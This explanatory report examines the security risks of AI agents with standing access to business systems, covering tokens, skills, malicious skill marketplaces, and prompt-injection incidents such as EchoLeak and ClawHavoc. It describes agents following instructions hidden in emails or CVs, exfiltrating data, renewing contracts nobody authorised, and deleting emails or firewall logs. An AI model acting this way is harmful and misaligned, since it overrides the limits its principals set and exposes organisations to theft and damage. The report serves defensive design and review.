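# Background AI agents with standing access to business systems: telling lower-risk from higher-risk designs

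## What standing access means and how agents cause harm

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out. While a chatbot produces text for a person to use as they see fit, an agent can send the email, change the customer record or pay the bill itself. Companies use agents to prepare meeting notes, sort support requests and process invoices, and many of these agents hold permissions that stay valid around the clock, even when nobody is watching. A company that rents its model from a supplier has little control over how the model behaves, but it does decide which systems the agent can reach.

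### The agent loop

The model inside an agent only produces text. Some of that text takes the form of a request to use a tool, meaning an operation that the model can call by name, such as searching a mailbox or updating a record. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, picks up the request and carries it out. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*. The cycle goes like this:

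1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with a list of the available tools.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool request, for example to list tomorrow's calendar entries.
3. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool request in it.

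One instruction can set off many of these cycles. Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user.

Every action passes through the harness, the software outside the model, so a company can set the harness to refuse a request or hold it until a person approves. The harness doesn't do this automatically. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, points out that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the machine it runs on. Codex, the agent Bolin describes, confines its own command-line tool to a restricted environment, but tools the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

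The loop also mixes fetched content with the user's instructions, though a security engineer would rather keep the two separate. An email that the harness fetches in step 3 becomes part of the text the model works from in step 4, so whoever wrote the email has some influence over what the agent does next.

### Connectors, tokens and standing access

Suppose an office manager wants an agent to post a brief on the day's meetings for the sales team by eight every morning. (OpenAI's *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* has a similar agent as its worked example.) The agent needs tools for reading the calendar, searching the customer notes and posting a message. It gets them through connectors, software that links it to outside services. A single calendar connector may supply tools for reading, creating and deleting entries.

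To set up the connector, the manager signs in to the calendar service and approves the link. The service then issues a token, a digital credential that lets its holder use the system within set limits. (This is unrelated to the "tokens" of text that an AI model processes.) Most connectors for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, use a common sign-in standard called OAuth 2.0, according to Anthropic's *General questions*, and the person's permissions on the outside service determine what Claude can access there.

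The manager may still be on the train at eight tomorrow, so to produce the morning brief, the agent needs permission that outlasts the manager's sign-in. Standing access is permission that stays valid between tasks, without anyone granting it again for each one. But the agent can also use that permission at any hour and for anything the token allows, whether or not a meeting brief requires it. If the manager's approval included deleting calendar entries, the agent can delete them.

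Concern about standing access predates AI agents. Microsoft protects the systems behind Microsoft 365 under a principle called "Zero Standing Access". The alternative to standing access is just-in-time access, which Microsoft's *Security Control v3* describes as temporary permission that users receive only when they need it.

### Three designs

Agents differ in who starts them, what they act through and whose permissions they use.

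A skill-based assistant works when a person asks it to. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the assistant loads when a task calls for it, such as a sales team's format for meeting briefs. During the session, the assistant acts through the skill and any tools the person has switched on, normally with that person's permissions. According to Anthropic's help page on connectors, Claude cannot reach a file or channel that the person couldn't open in the source system. An exception is a custom connector with a shared credential, which can reach whatever that credential can access, no matter who is asking.

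A background agent starts on a schedule or in response to an event, such as an incoming message or a signal from another program, and works in connected systems without a person watching. It acts mostly through connectors and other direct links between programs. Often no one is signed in whose permissions it could use, so it uses its own account or a connection that several people share. For example, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack, the workplace chat service, cannot pause a run while each user signs in. A colleague with no access to the customer database may then be able to get its contents by asking the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* warns builders of this risk if they connect a shared agent through their personal account.

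An interface-operating agent reads the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, as a person would. A person or a schedule can start it. It needs no connector because it works through the same windows and web pages that staff use, and it has the permissions of whichever accounts are signed in on that machine. It runs in the same loop as other agents, and Anthropic lists desktop and browser control among the tools that an application runs for the model, alongside file editing and shell commands. A connector can be limited to one narrow operation, but an agent that works through the screen can press any button the account holder could.

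Real products mix these designs. OpenAI's *Workspace agents* defines an agent by its trigger, its process (which may include skills), and the tools or systems it connects to. A person, a schedule, a Slack message or another program can start the same ChatGPT workspace agent, and its builder chooses for each connected app whether the agent uses the account of the person running it or an account of its own. In Slack, Claude's permissions can change within a single channel. Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* explains that a task someone requests can run with that person's permissions and under their name, while work Claude starts on its own uses only the connections an administrator attached to the channel. An approver can therefore learn little from a product's name and needs to answer the three questions for each job: who starts it, through what, and with whose permissions.

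### Mistakes and manipulation

An agent can cause harm without an attacker. It may misread a request, update the wrong customer's record, or find a shortcut that meets the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Five Eyes cyber agencies, treats such failures separately from malicious exploitation.

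Attackers manipulate agents through untrusted content, meaning text or images that someone outside the organisation, or without authority over the task, could have written. Examples include incoming mail, web pages, support tickets and supplier invoices. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such content and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to that system can still manipulate it by adding invisible text to their CV telling the model to approve them for interview.

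David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 because he kept meeting security professionals who mistook prompt injection for a familiar problem, SQL injection. In that attack, which is nearly thirty years old, someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Engineers prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV are both just text. Developers can train models to give priority to instructions from the right source, mark outside content as data, or scan for attacks. David C accepts that these measures make injection harder, but he thinks it "very possible" that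 none of them will ever stop it entirely, and he advises suspicion of any product that claims to.

He proposes to think of the model as a confused deputy, a term for a trusted program that someone with less authority misuses. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" set at the computing company Tymshare, decades before language-model agents existed. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own home directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

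The customer could not have written to that file directly, but the compiler could because it had authority from both the customer and the company. It had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given write. Hardy stresses that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became dangerous when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission, although the part of the program that did the damage had not changed. An agent that has summarised incoming mail harmlessly for months can become dangerous in the same way when it gets a connector to the payment system.

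Hardy's remedy was for each party to hand the program a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so that the customer's output can only go where the customer may write. This works because a programmer knows, line by line, on whose behalf the compiler is acting. With a language model, nobody can reliably trace a tool request back to the sentence that prompted it, which is why David C calls the model "inherently confusable". He repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes content from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an agent that reads mail from strangers should have no tool that the company would refuse to a stranger. Much of what companies want from a mail-reading agent would break this rule.

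An agent's mistakes mostly occur in the work it is already doing, and many are trivial. An attacker picks the most damaging action available, so David C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. In both cases, the agent can do only what its tools and credentials permit.

### Blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI's August guide offers a way to estimate that limit. It starts with the reachable surface, which is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. The blast radius is the harm still possible with all enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can cause before another independent decision is needed. The guide provides no scale for any of these, so two careful reviewers may well reach different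 answers, but these concepts are still useful for comparing deployments.

By definition, only enforced limits reduce an agent's blast radius. If the morning-brief agent's instructions tell it never to delete a calendar entry, its blast radius still includes an empty calendar, because a mistake or an injection can override an instruction. Removing the delete permission from the agent's token prevents that outcome.

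An agent's maximum completed effect depends on how much it can do before a person must decide something. For example, an agent that can make a hundred payments of up to €500 each, with no decision required between them, has a maximum completed effect of €50,000. Requiring approval for one action may also leave other harms possible. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply before it is sent. The approval limits sending, but it does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or prevent those records from leaking by another permitted path.

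### A valid credential is not permission to act

OpenAI's main example in the guide is an agent that processes invoices. An employee compares each invoice with the purchase order and the vendor's record, and asks someone when a detail looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops at anything outside them. The agent can interpret the invoice and related letters, and can continue when information is missing, which makes it useful but also creates risk.

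Suppose the agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service, which invoice processing depends on, is about to lapse, so it tries to renew it. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit. The agent's credential is valid and the payment system accepts the request. But renewing the subscription creates a contract with legal consequences, and nobody gave the agent that job. In OpenAI's comparison, the employee recognises a new commitment and refers it to someone more senior, the conventional software stops because no rule covers the case, and the agent may conclude that the renewal helps with its task.

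Every control in this scenario works as designed, and there is no attacker. The controls check whether the credential is genuine, whether the vendor is allowed, and whether the amount is too high, but none checks whether the payment belongs to the task. Checking that would require other information, such as whether an approved purchase order exists for the payment. OpenAI's own solution is to limit the agent's authority to paying routine invoices and to require independent approval for any new commitment.

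Someone deciding whether to approve this agent has to judge its privilege scope, the irreversible actions within that scope, and its approval points. Privilege scope means the data and systems the agent can reach, and the actions it can take, with its credentials and tools. For this agent, that includes whether it can pay any vendor or only listed ones, and whether the same token also opens the contracts folder.

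An action is irreversible if its effect cannot be fully undone by the time someone notices it. A bank may be able to recall a payment within an hour but not a week later, so a payment that a clerk could reverse at her desk may be final if a background agent makes it on a Friday night and nobody notices until Monday. Reading data can also be irreversible, because it can disclose information, and a company cannot always take back a disclosure.

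An approval point is a step at which the agent must stop until a person allows the action. A single setting can determine whether there is one. ChatGPT workspace agents ask by default before they change anything in a connected app, but OpenAI's documentation shows that the builder can switch this to "Never ask" for some apps. The agent's maximum completed effect then increases from a request for approval to the change itself.

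## Assistants that use skills on request

A purchasing department answers the same few kinds of supplier email every week, about late payments, extended deadlines and rejected deliveries. Someone who handles them well can write down the department's rules, add a template and save both as a skill. Any colleague can then open the assistant, give it an email and get a draft reply that follows the rules. Because a person starts the task and reads the result, this is usually the easiest design to approve. The remaining risks depend largely on who wrote the skill and what the assistant could already do before anyone installed it.

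### How a skill loads and runs

A skill is a folder whose only required file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents, according to Agent Skills' *what are skills*, an introduction to the open format. Anthropic released the format in 2025, and several companies' assistants now support it.

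The assistant doesn't take all of this in at once. Anthropic's *Skills overview* describes three stages:

1. At the start of a session, the assistant loads only the name and description of each installed skill, at about 100 tokens of text per skill.
2. When a request matches a description, it loads the full SKILL.md.
3. It opens the other files only if the task needs them.

A person can also call a skill by typing its name. Once loaded, the instructions stay in the conversation and affect later replies too.

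The model can use a script without reading it. The harness runs the script and returns the output, and, as Anthropic notes, the code stays out of the conversation. This saves space, but it also means nobody should rely on the model to notice when a script does more than its description states.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill can also contain commands that Claude Code runs before the model sees the skill. The model receives each command's output, such as today's list of open orders, in place of the command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code never prompts the user about these commands. It checks them against its permission rules and, outside its "auto mode", cancels the whole skill if the rules don't already allow a command. A company can switch the feature off for skills that its staff write or install.

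### A skill adds know-how, not access

An assistant using a skill normally has the same permissions it had before. A skill for booking expenses cannot book anything if the assistant has no connection to the accounting system. An assistant that has a delete tool keeps it even when the skill it is using is described as read-only.

When an assistant runs on an employee's own computer, a skill's scripts run with the employee's full privileges, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The skill adds no new permissions, but it can use everything the employee's account can open, including saved passwords and files from unrelated projects.

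Some products let a skill change when the assistant has to ask for permission. In Claude Code, a skill's author can list tools in a field called `allowed-tools`. According to the current English documentation, Claude can then use those tools without asking until the user sends the next message, and every other tool remains available under the usual rules. The field's name can be mistaken for a limit, and an older text that survives in the Chinese translation of Anthropic's documentation described it as one. That text included an example skill named "safe-file-reader" that could supposedly only read files. A company that wrote its skills from the older text may wrongly believe that some of them are read-only.

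Pre-approval removes an approval point but leaves the privilege scope unchanged. The skill's author, who may be a stranger, decides whether to use pre-approval.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* stated that this field's pre-approvals in a shared project took effect only after the user had marked the project folder as trusted. By October that condition had gone, and Claude Code now applies them even in unattended runs in folders that nobody has marked as trusted. Anthropic advises users to check the field before they run Claude Code in a shared project. An organisation can also set recent versions to ignore the field in project and personal skills, and its own rules and the normal prompts then apply.

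A second field, `disallowed-tools`, does remove tools, but only until the user's next message. Suppose the supplier-reply skill uses it to remove the sending tool. When the clerk gets a draft and types "shorter, please", the skill's instructions are still in the conversation, but the sending tool is available again. The field is also specific to Claude Code and isn't part of the open format, so uploading a skill that contains it to a claude.ai account produces an error. A lasting limit belongs in the company's permission settings or in the token's scope.

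### What the person at the keyboard can and cannot catch

When a person is present, a bad draft wastes a minute of their time. A skill's instructions are in plain language, so a purchasing manager can check them without reading code. A team that keeps them under version control can see who changed which line and restore an earlier version.

For skills that do more than draft, such as ones that send messages or release software, Anthropic recommends a setting that prevents Claude from starting the skill on its own. If Claude tries anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and tells Claude not to carry out the same steps another way. Claude Code enforces the block but not the instruction, so Claude may still be able to reach the same result with its ordinary tools.

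A person can only catch what appears on the screen. One of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues found, called "email", secretly copied every message to an attacker. Each message would have looked normal to the sender.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, call the difference between what users approve and what a skill actually does the "consent gap". Users typically approve a skill as a whole without reviewing its individual capabilities. Updates can widen the gap. When someone signs in to Claude Code with a claude.ai account, the program downloads the skills enabled for that account and checks for changes about every ten minutes while the person works. It applies any edits to the running session without a restart, so the text in use may differ from what a manager approved earlier that day. Claude Code limits the risk by not running commands embedded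 in these downloaded skills on a user's own machine.

Skills can also run with no person present. Scheduled sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, load the same account skills as sessions that someone starts by hand. A skill approved because a clerk would read every draft can therefore run at night with no one reading the drafts. The company then has a background agent that the earlier approval doesn't cover. The setting that keeps Claude from starting a skill also stops Claude Code from running that skill as the prompt of a scheduled task, which is a good reason to use the setting for any skill that depends on a human reader.

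### Studies of public skill collections

Anyone can publish a skill, and public collections list tens of thousands of them. Yi Liu is first author of two studies of the same two collections, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, made about a month apart. One found that 26.1% of skills were vulnerable, and the other found that 0.16% were malicious. These figures can both be right because they measure different things.

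For the higher figure, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills, those not in English and those whose source had disappeared. One scanner searched the text and scripts for known risky patterns, and a set of ready-made filters checked for problems such as hidden text and leaked passwords. A language model then reviewed every skill that either tool had flagged and classified 8,126 as vulnerable.

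"Vulnerable" here includes code written to steal passwords, but also careless code and poor habits such as not specifying the exact version of an outside software library. The team considered the patterns in 5.2% of skills serious enough to suggest malicious intent. To check the scanner, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing its verdicts, but nobody confirmed the flags one by one. Measured against the researchers' labels, 86.7% of the scanner's flags were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. Allowing for these errors and for changes in the model's verdicts between runs, the team estimates that 23% to 30% of skills are vulnerable.

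Liu, Chen and colleagues set out to count only deliberate attacks. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills and used pattern matching and a language model to narrow them to 4,287 suspects. They ran each suspect in an isolated environment planted with fake credentials and watched what it did. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious, such as the fake credentials leaving the machine. Two of the researchers then independently examined all 762 and counted a skill as malicious only if both agreed, which left 157. Most of the rest were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security-testing programs, whose normal function involves handling sensitive things.

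The collections' operators removed all 157 skills after the team reported them. The paper treats the removals as outside confirmation, although operators have little reason to defend a skill that researchers have reported as malware.

The figure of 0.16% is a minimum. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, and when the team re-examined a sample of 413 unconfirmed suspects, 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired in that time. Such a trigger doesn't prove malice, but if even a modest share of them were attacks, the true number would be several times higher. The team also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. For a company choosing from these collections, the two studies together suggest that about one skill in four needs fixing or explaining, and that at least one in about 630 is an attack.

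Liu, Wang and colleagues describe skills with scripts as 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable than those without, but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference when vulnerabilities are this common. Working back from the overall rate gives a vulnerability rate of about 40% for skills with scripts and 24% for those without. Banning scripts would help, but many skills would still have vulnerabilities in their text.

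Any such percentage also depends on how the researchers drew their sample. A single actor who impersonated well-known brands was behind 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills, so one actor's output can double the rate. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) scanned 6,309 listings on skillsmp and the marketplace ClawHub in July and August. It sampled the middle of the popularity range because the most popular skills already get scrutiny and skills that nobody installs do no harm. Even in that sample, the median publisher had one listing and the largest had 266.

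The share of skills that marketplaces' own scanners mark as suspicious varies widely. *Context Matters* (2026) reports 46.8% on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Most of these warnings are probably false alarms, since Liu, Chen and colleagues could confirm as malicious only 3.7% of the skills they had flagged. Frequent false alarms are also a problem because people who see a warning on every second skill will stop reading warnings.

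### ClawHavoc

ClawHub, the main marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, has also had the largest documented attack. Koi Security began auditing the marketplace in late January 2026 and on 1 February disclosed a coordinated campaign, now known as ClawHavoc. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), by 5 February analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

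The skills installed programs that steal keys to paid AI services, server login keys, saved browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Mac and Windows computers. The attackers gave these skills names resembling those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings, so that they ranked above the real ones. A buyer who compared reviews and chose the most popular option would have been more likely to pick a malicious skill.

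To publish on ClawHub, the attackers needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. No marketplace linked publishers to verified identities, so nobody could have told the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance.

In January, Liu, Chen and colleagues crawled two collections of nearly 100,000 skills and found 157 malicious ones. Their crawl did not include a third collection, ClawHub, which held over a thousand malicious skills from a single campaign.

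### What scanning misses

Marketplaces responded to such reports by scanning the skills they offer. ClawHub checks skills for known malware and uses a language model to analyse their code, according to *SkillProbe* (2026). In June, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) still found malicious skills that anyone could install from three live marketplaces.

Malicious skills are hard to detect partly because the attack is often in the written instructions. Of the 632 problems that Liu, Chen and colleagues catalogued in their 157 malicious skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in program code. A conventional code scanner has no pattern to match a polite sentence that asks the assistant to include a confidential file "for quality purposes". Neither the name nor the length of a skill helped to identify the malicious ones, and one of the worst was a calculator.

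Liu, Wang and colleagues examined the eleven vulnerable skills their scanner had missed in the test set and found harmful actions described in harmless words, code that activated only under certain conditions, and web addresses assembled only at runtime. Of the 12,847 skills that at least one of their two detection tools flagged, both flagged only 128. The team takes this as a sign that the tools complement each other, but it could equally mean that a third tool would find thousands more.

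The June study judged skills from SKILL.md alone, which avoids the danger of running them but cannot reveal a harmful script behind innocent instructions. Scanning skills one at a time also cannot show the risks of combining them. OpenAI warns in its August guide that an agent with both access to sensitive data and the ability to send data outside can leak it, even if each capability passed review separately.

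Scanners also can't detect instructions that are wrong for the company's business. A skill for replying to suppliers might promise payment within seven days when the contracts allow sixty. It would contain no malware and would pass every test described here.

### Reviewing a skill that drafts supplier replies

OpenAI advises companies to choose skills they own, with known reviewers and dependencies, over skills downloaded from open collections. It treats scanning as a supplement to this practice. A company could review the supplier-reply skill as follows.

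1. Name an owner. One person in purchasing answers for the content and can have the skill switched off. The owner writes down who may use it and its expected effect, here "saves an unsent draft in the user's mailbox". Anything beyond that effect is then a fault that staff can recognise.

2. Establish the source. A skill like this is a page or two of house rules, so writing it in-house takes an afternoon and a download saves little. If the team does start from a public skill, it should copy the files into the company's own repository and review that copy. After ClawHavoc, download counts and ratings are no evidence of quality.

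3. Read every file, and refuse scripts by default. Drafting a letter needs none. The reviewer should open the files in an editor that shows comments and invisible characters, and should reject any instruction to keep something from the user. If the owner insists on a script, someone who can read code has to explain what each part does.

4. List the tools the skill calls. This one needs to read the email thread, look up the purchase order and save a draft. It has no need to send or delete mail, or to change a supplier's bank details. The company should block those tools in its permission settings, because a restriction in the skill lapses with the next message. The reviewer also checks which tools the skill pre-approves. Reading a purchase order is a reasonable entry, and a general permission to run commands is not.

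5. Check network use. The mail system and the purchasing records are the only places this skill should contact. Any other address in the folder is a reason to stop the review until the owner can account for it. If the assistant can run code, the company should also block connections to other destinations, since the reviewer may have overlooked one.

6. Set the update rule. Approval applies to one version, and a second person has to approve every change, including changes to templates. It matters where the approved copy is stored. In Claude Code, as documented in August, a personal skill overrides a project skill with the same name, so an employee's old private version can silently replace the reviewed one. A skill that an administrator installs for the whole organisation overrides both. The owner should also repeat the review when the assistant gets a new connector, even if the skill hasn't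 changed, because of the problem that Hardy described.

7. Test it before release. Anthropic suggests running realistic requests in fresh sessions, once with the skill and once without, and comparing the results. A dozen old supplier emails will do.

Reading a skill is fairly quick. The researchers who labelled skills for Liu, Wang and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each. They had experience in security testing but still disagreed on 34 of the 200 skills before discussing them, which is a good reason to have a second reader.

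At least one test email should contain a planted instruction, such as a request to attach a competing supplier's price list. Every real supplier email is untrusted content, however well the skill is written. If the assistant complies with the planted instruction, the company should remove the assistant's access to other suppliers' prices rather than add a warning to the skill.

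## Background agents connected to business systems

The purchasing department could let every incoming supplier email start the assistant instead of waiting for a clerk to open it. The skill, the model and the connectors might stay the same, but the department would now have a background agent. People outside the company could start it, nobody would watch it work, and it would need permissions that stay valid overnight.

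### One run from trigger to log

A trigger is a condition that starts an agent, such as a time of day or a new message. The invoice agent in OpenAI's August guide could start when an invoice arrives by email. Under the arrangement that OpenAI recommends, a run would go roughly like this:

1. A supplier's invoice arrives in the accounts mailbox and triggers a run.
2. The platform creates a task, which identifies the agent, who or what started it, and what the work covers, here the payment of routine invoices.
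3. The agent's software exchanges the task's token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for one system.
4. The agent reads the invoice and looks up the purchase order and the vendor's record.
5. The agent requests a payment. A control outside the model compares the request with the limits of the task, then allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person.
6. The payment system pays the supplier and returns a confirmation.
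7. The platform logs the request, the decision and the result, and the short-lived credentials expire.

Many companies skip steps 2 and 3 and give the agent one long-lived credential for every run. The password-management company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms, and 40% of the developers said they give agents persistent access, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026). Such an agent can pay routine invoices just as well, but at step 5 the control has no task to compare the payment with. It can check only general limits such as the amount, so it would allow the unwanted subscription renewal in OpenAI's example.

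### What changes when nobody is watching

When a clerk runs the assistant, a supplier's email has no effect until the clerk decides to use it. With an email trigger, the sender decides when the agent runs, how often, and what text it works from. The company can limit the trigger to known suppliers' addresses, which keeps out strangers but not an attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox. In the 1Password survey, 47% of developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions buried in a web page, document, email or tool output. Help Net Security doesn't break that figure down by seriousness, so it may include many trivial cases.

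An unattended agent may repeat a mistake until someone finds out, whereas a person watching the assistant work can stop it after the first one. In a survey by the security vendor Trellix, 600 security chiefs said it takes about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). Employees caused most of those incidents, so the figures are only a rough guide to agents. Still, an agent handling one invoice every ten minutes would process 90 in those fifteen hours.

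Background agents may also keep notes from one run to the next. If the invoice agent misreads a letter and notes that a supplier has changed banks, it may send every later payment for that supplier to the wrong account, long after the letter is no longer in its context. An attacker could also plant such a note, and OpenAI advises companies to test for this.

An agent can also lose an important instruction when a conversation grows too long for the model and the harness shortens it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenClaw assistant whose user had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. Shortening the conversation removed that instruction, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails. It could not have done so if it had lacked delete access.

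Clearing an agent's memory doesn't reverse what it has already changed elsewhere. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent that edits a configuration file and so affects later software releases. Similarly, if the invoice agent has saved the wrong bank account in the vendor's record, someone has to correct the record as well as the agent's notes.

Finally, a shared agent can fetch data that the person asking isn't allowed to open, as with the customer database in Slack. Goel, who works at Microsoft, points out that an attacker who takes over one employee's account can also use the agent's wider access, even when all the software is working correctly.

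Goel also ran a small experiment with GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, in four scenarios. Without safeguards, the agent followed planted instructions in nine of ten runs. In another scenario, it accessed secrets that happened to be available in its environment in all ten runs. Goel built the scenarios to expose these weaknesses, so the results show that the weaknesses exist but not how often they cause problems in workplaces.

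### The procurement agent and the patching agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners included several invented failure scenarios in their May 2026 guidance. These scenarios make it easy to trace a failure back to a design choice, but they are not evidence that such failures have happened.

In one scenario, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To save time, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on this agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges through it. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

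In another example, an agent installs software updates on company devices and can write anywhere in their file systems. A malicious insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs in the same request. The agent does both. Firewall logs record network connections, so deleting them could hide an earlier intrusion.

| Failure | Design choice behind it | Safer choice |
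|---|---|---|
| A minor tool gives an attacker control of payments | One agent has access to finance, email and contracts | Use separate agents with separate credentials |
| The agent keeps access it doesn't need | The organisation reviews permissions only at deployment | Check authorisation at every request |
| Other agents act on false output | They trust the procurement agent without checking | Check what passes between agents |
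| The attacker's actions look legitimate in the logs | The organisation relies on the agent's identity alone | Log who or what started each action, and set alerts for unusual ones |
| The patching agent deletes firewall logs | It can write to the whole file system | Allow it to change only what an update requires |
| An unauthorised person gets the logs deleted | The system checks the agent's permissions but not the requester's | Check both before acting |

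The attacker in the procurement case doesn't have to deceive the model, so a prompt-injection filter might not detect the attack. The patching agent receives an open request, in ordinary language, to delete logs. A more cautious model might question the request, but an agent without write access to the logs could not carry it out. The agencies recommend withholding that access and having a person review any request to delete logs. They generally advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out both of these agents as described.

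### EchoLeak and what followed

In 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office documents and mail, send internal data to an outsider. The flaw became known as EchoLeak. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly reported events, the attack didn't require the user to click on anything in the email. The user only had to be working with Copilot, which then retrieved the email by itself.

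Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Kumar and colleagues list EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, although the paper they cite calls it a "real-world" exploit. They also class Copilot as an assistant here, since a person had started the session. If incoming mail had triggered Copilot, the attacker would not have needed to wait for a person to start one.

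Researchers have kept finding flaws of this kind. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University collected incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 17 that involved enterprise agents, they attributed 15 to instructions in untrusted content. They also rebuilt many of the incidents as offline tests. In the tests with untrusted instructions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm. Two OpenAI models caused harm in 7% and 9% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 22%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 28%.

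Some current models therefore resist many of the published attacks, though a few of the tests were easier to withstand than attacks on the original products. Eleven of the rebuilt incidents lacked a product detail that the public report had left out. After the team restored these details, eight of the eleven produced the original harm at least once. These eight included ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent platform, and a data leak from the workplace app Notion. A company choosing an agent should ask for injection tests of the finished product, because tests of the model alone can miss such flaws. If incoming email triggers the agent, an attacker can also keep trying, so even a low success rate per attempt is a concern.

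### Damage without an attacker

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), by Halamish and Tokarev of the data security vendor Cyera, reports 188 cases in which AI systems harmed organisations with no outside attacker involved. They started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to enterprises, including the 188.

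The total of 188 is hard to rely on. Halamish and Tokarev define it once as cases of harm without an attacker and elsewhere as cases that involved a company's production systems. Their three categories add up to 218, which matches neither of their totals. Their material includes robotaxis that stopped and stranded passengers, and complaints that individual users posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They also count three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. The identical amounts suggest that some of these could be the same incident reported more than once. Kumar and colleagues had to merge 115 duplicates out of 602 candidates when they compiled their own catalogue.

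The collection is more useful as a source of examples. In one of the $47,000 cases, an agent made 2.3 million requests to a service over a weekend. Deletions account for 65 cases, mostly by coding agents, including the loss of the production database at the software company PocketOS. Another 23 involve damage that nobody notices at first, such as invented records that look real. These are probably the more relevant warning for an agent that updates customer or supplier data, because a wrong entry may be harder to notice than an empty database.

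Wang and colleagues offer more independent evidence. They tried to check every report against its most detailed source, and corrected 76 of 253 records. In one case, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. They kept 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm in practice. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Among the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 76 were prompt injections.

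So researchers may be concentrating on attacks while companies suffer mostly from mistakes. But public reports probably exaggerate the difference, since a company will almost certainly notice a deleted database but may never discover a quiet theft of data. The evidence also comes largely from software development. Coding agents caused 21 of the 25 incidents in which an agent acted on the wrong target. Only two of the 17 enterprise incidents had a cause other than untrusted instructions, which is too few to estimate how often an agent that handles invoices or customer records makes mistakes.

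We can't calculate a failure rate from any of these collections, because nobody knows how many agent runs ended well. The number of incidents also depends on what the compilers count. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) began with 3,754 records from two public databases and kept 695 incidents, several times as many as Wang and colleagues did.

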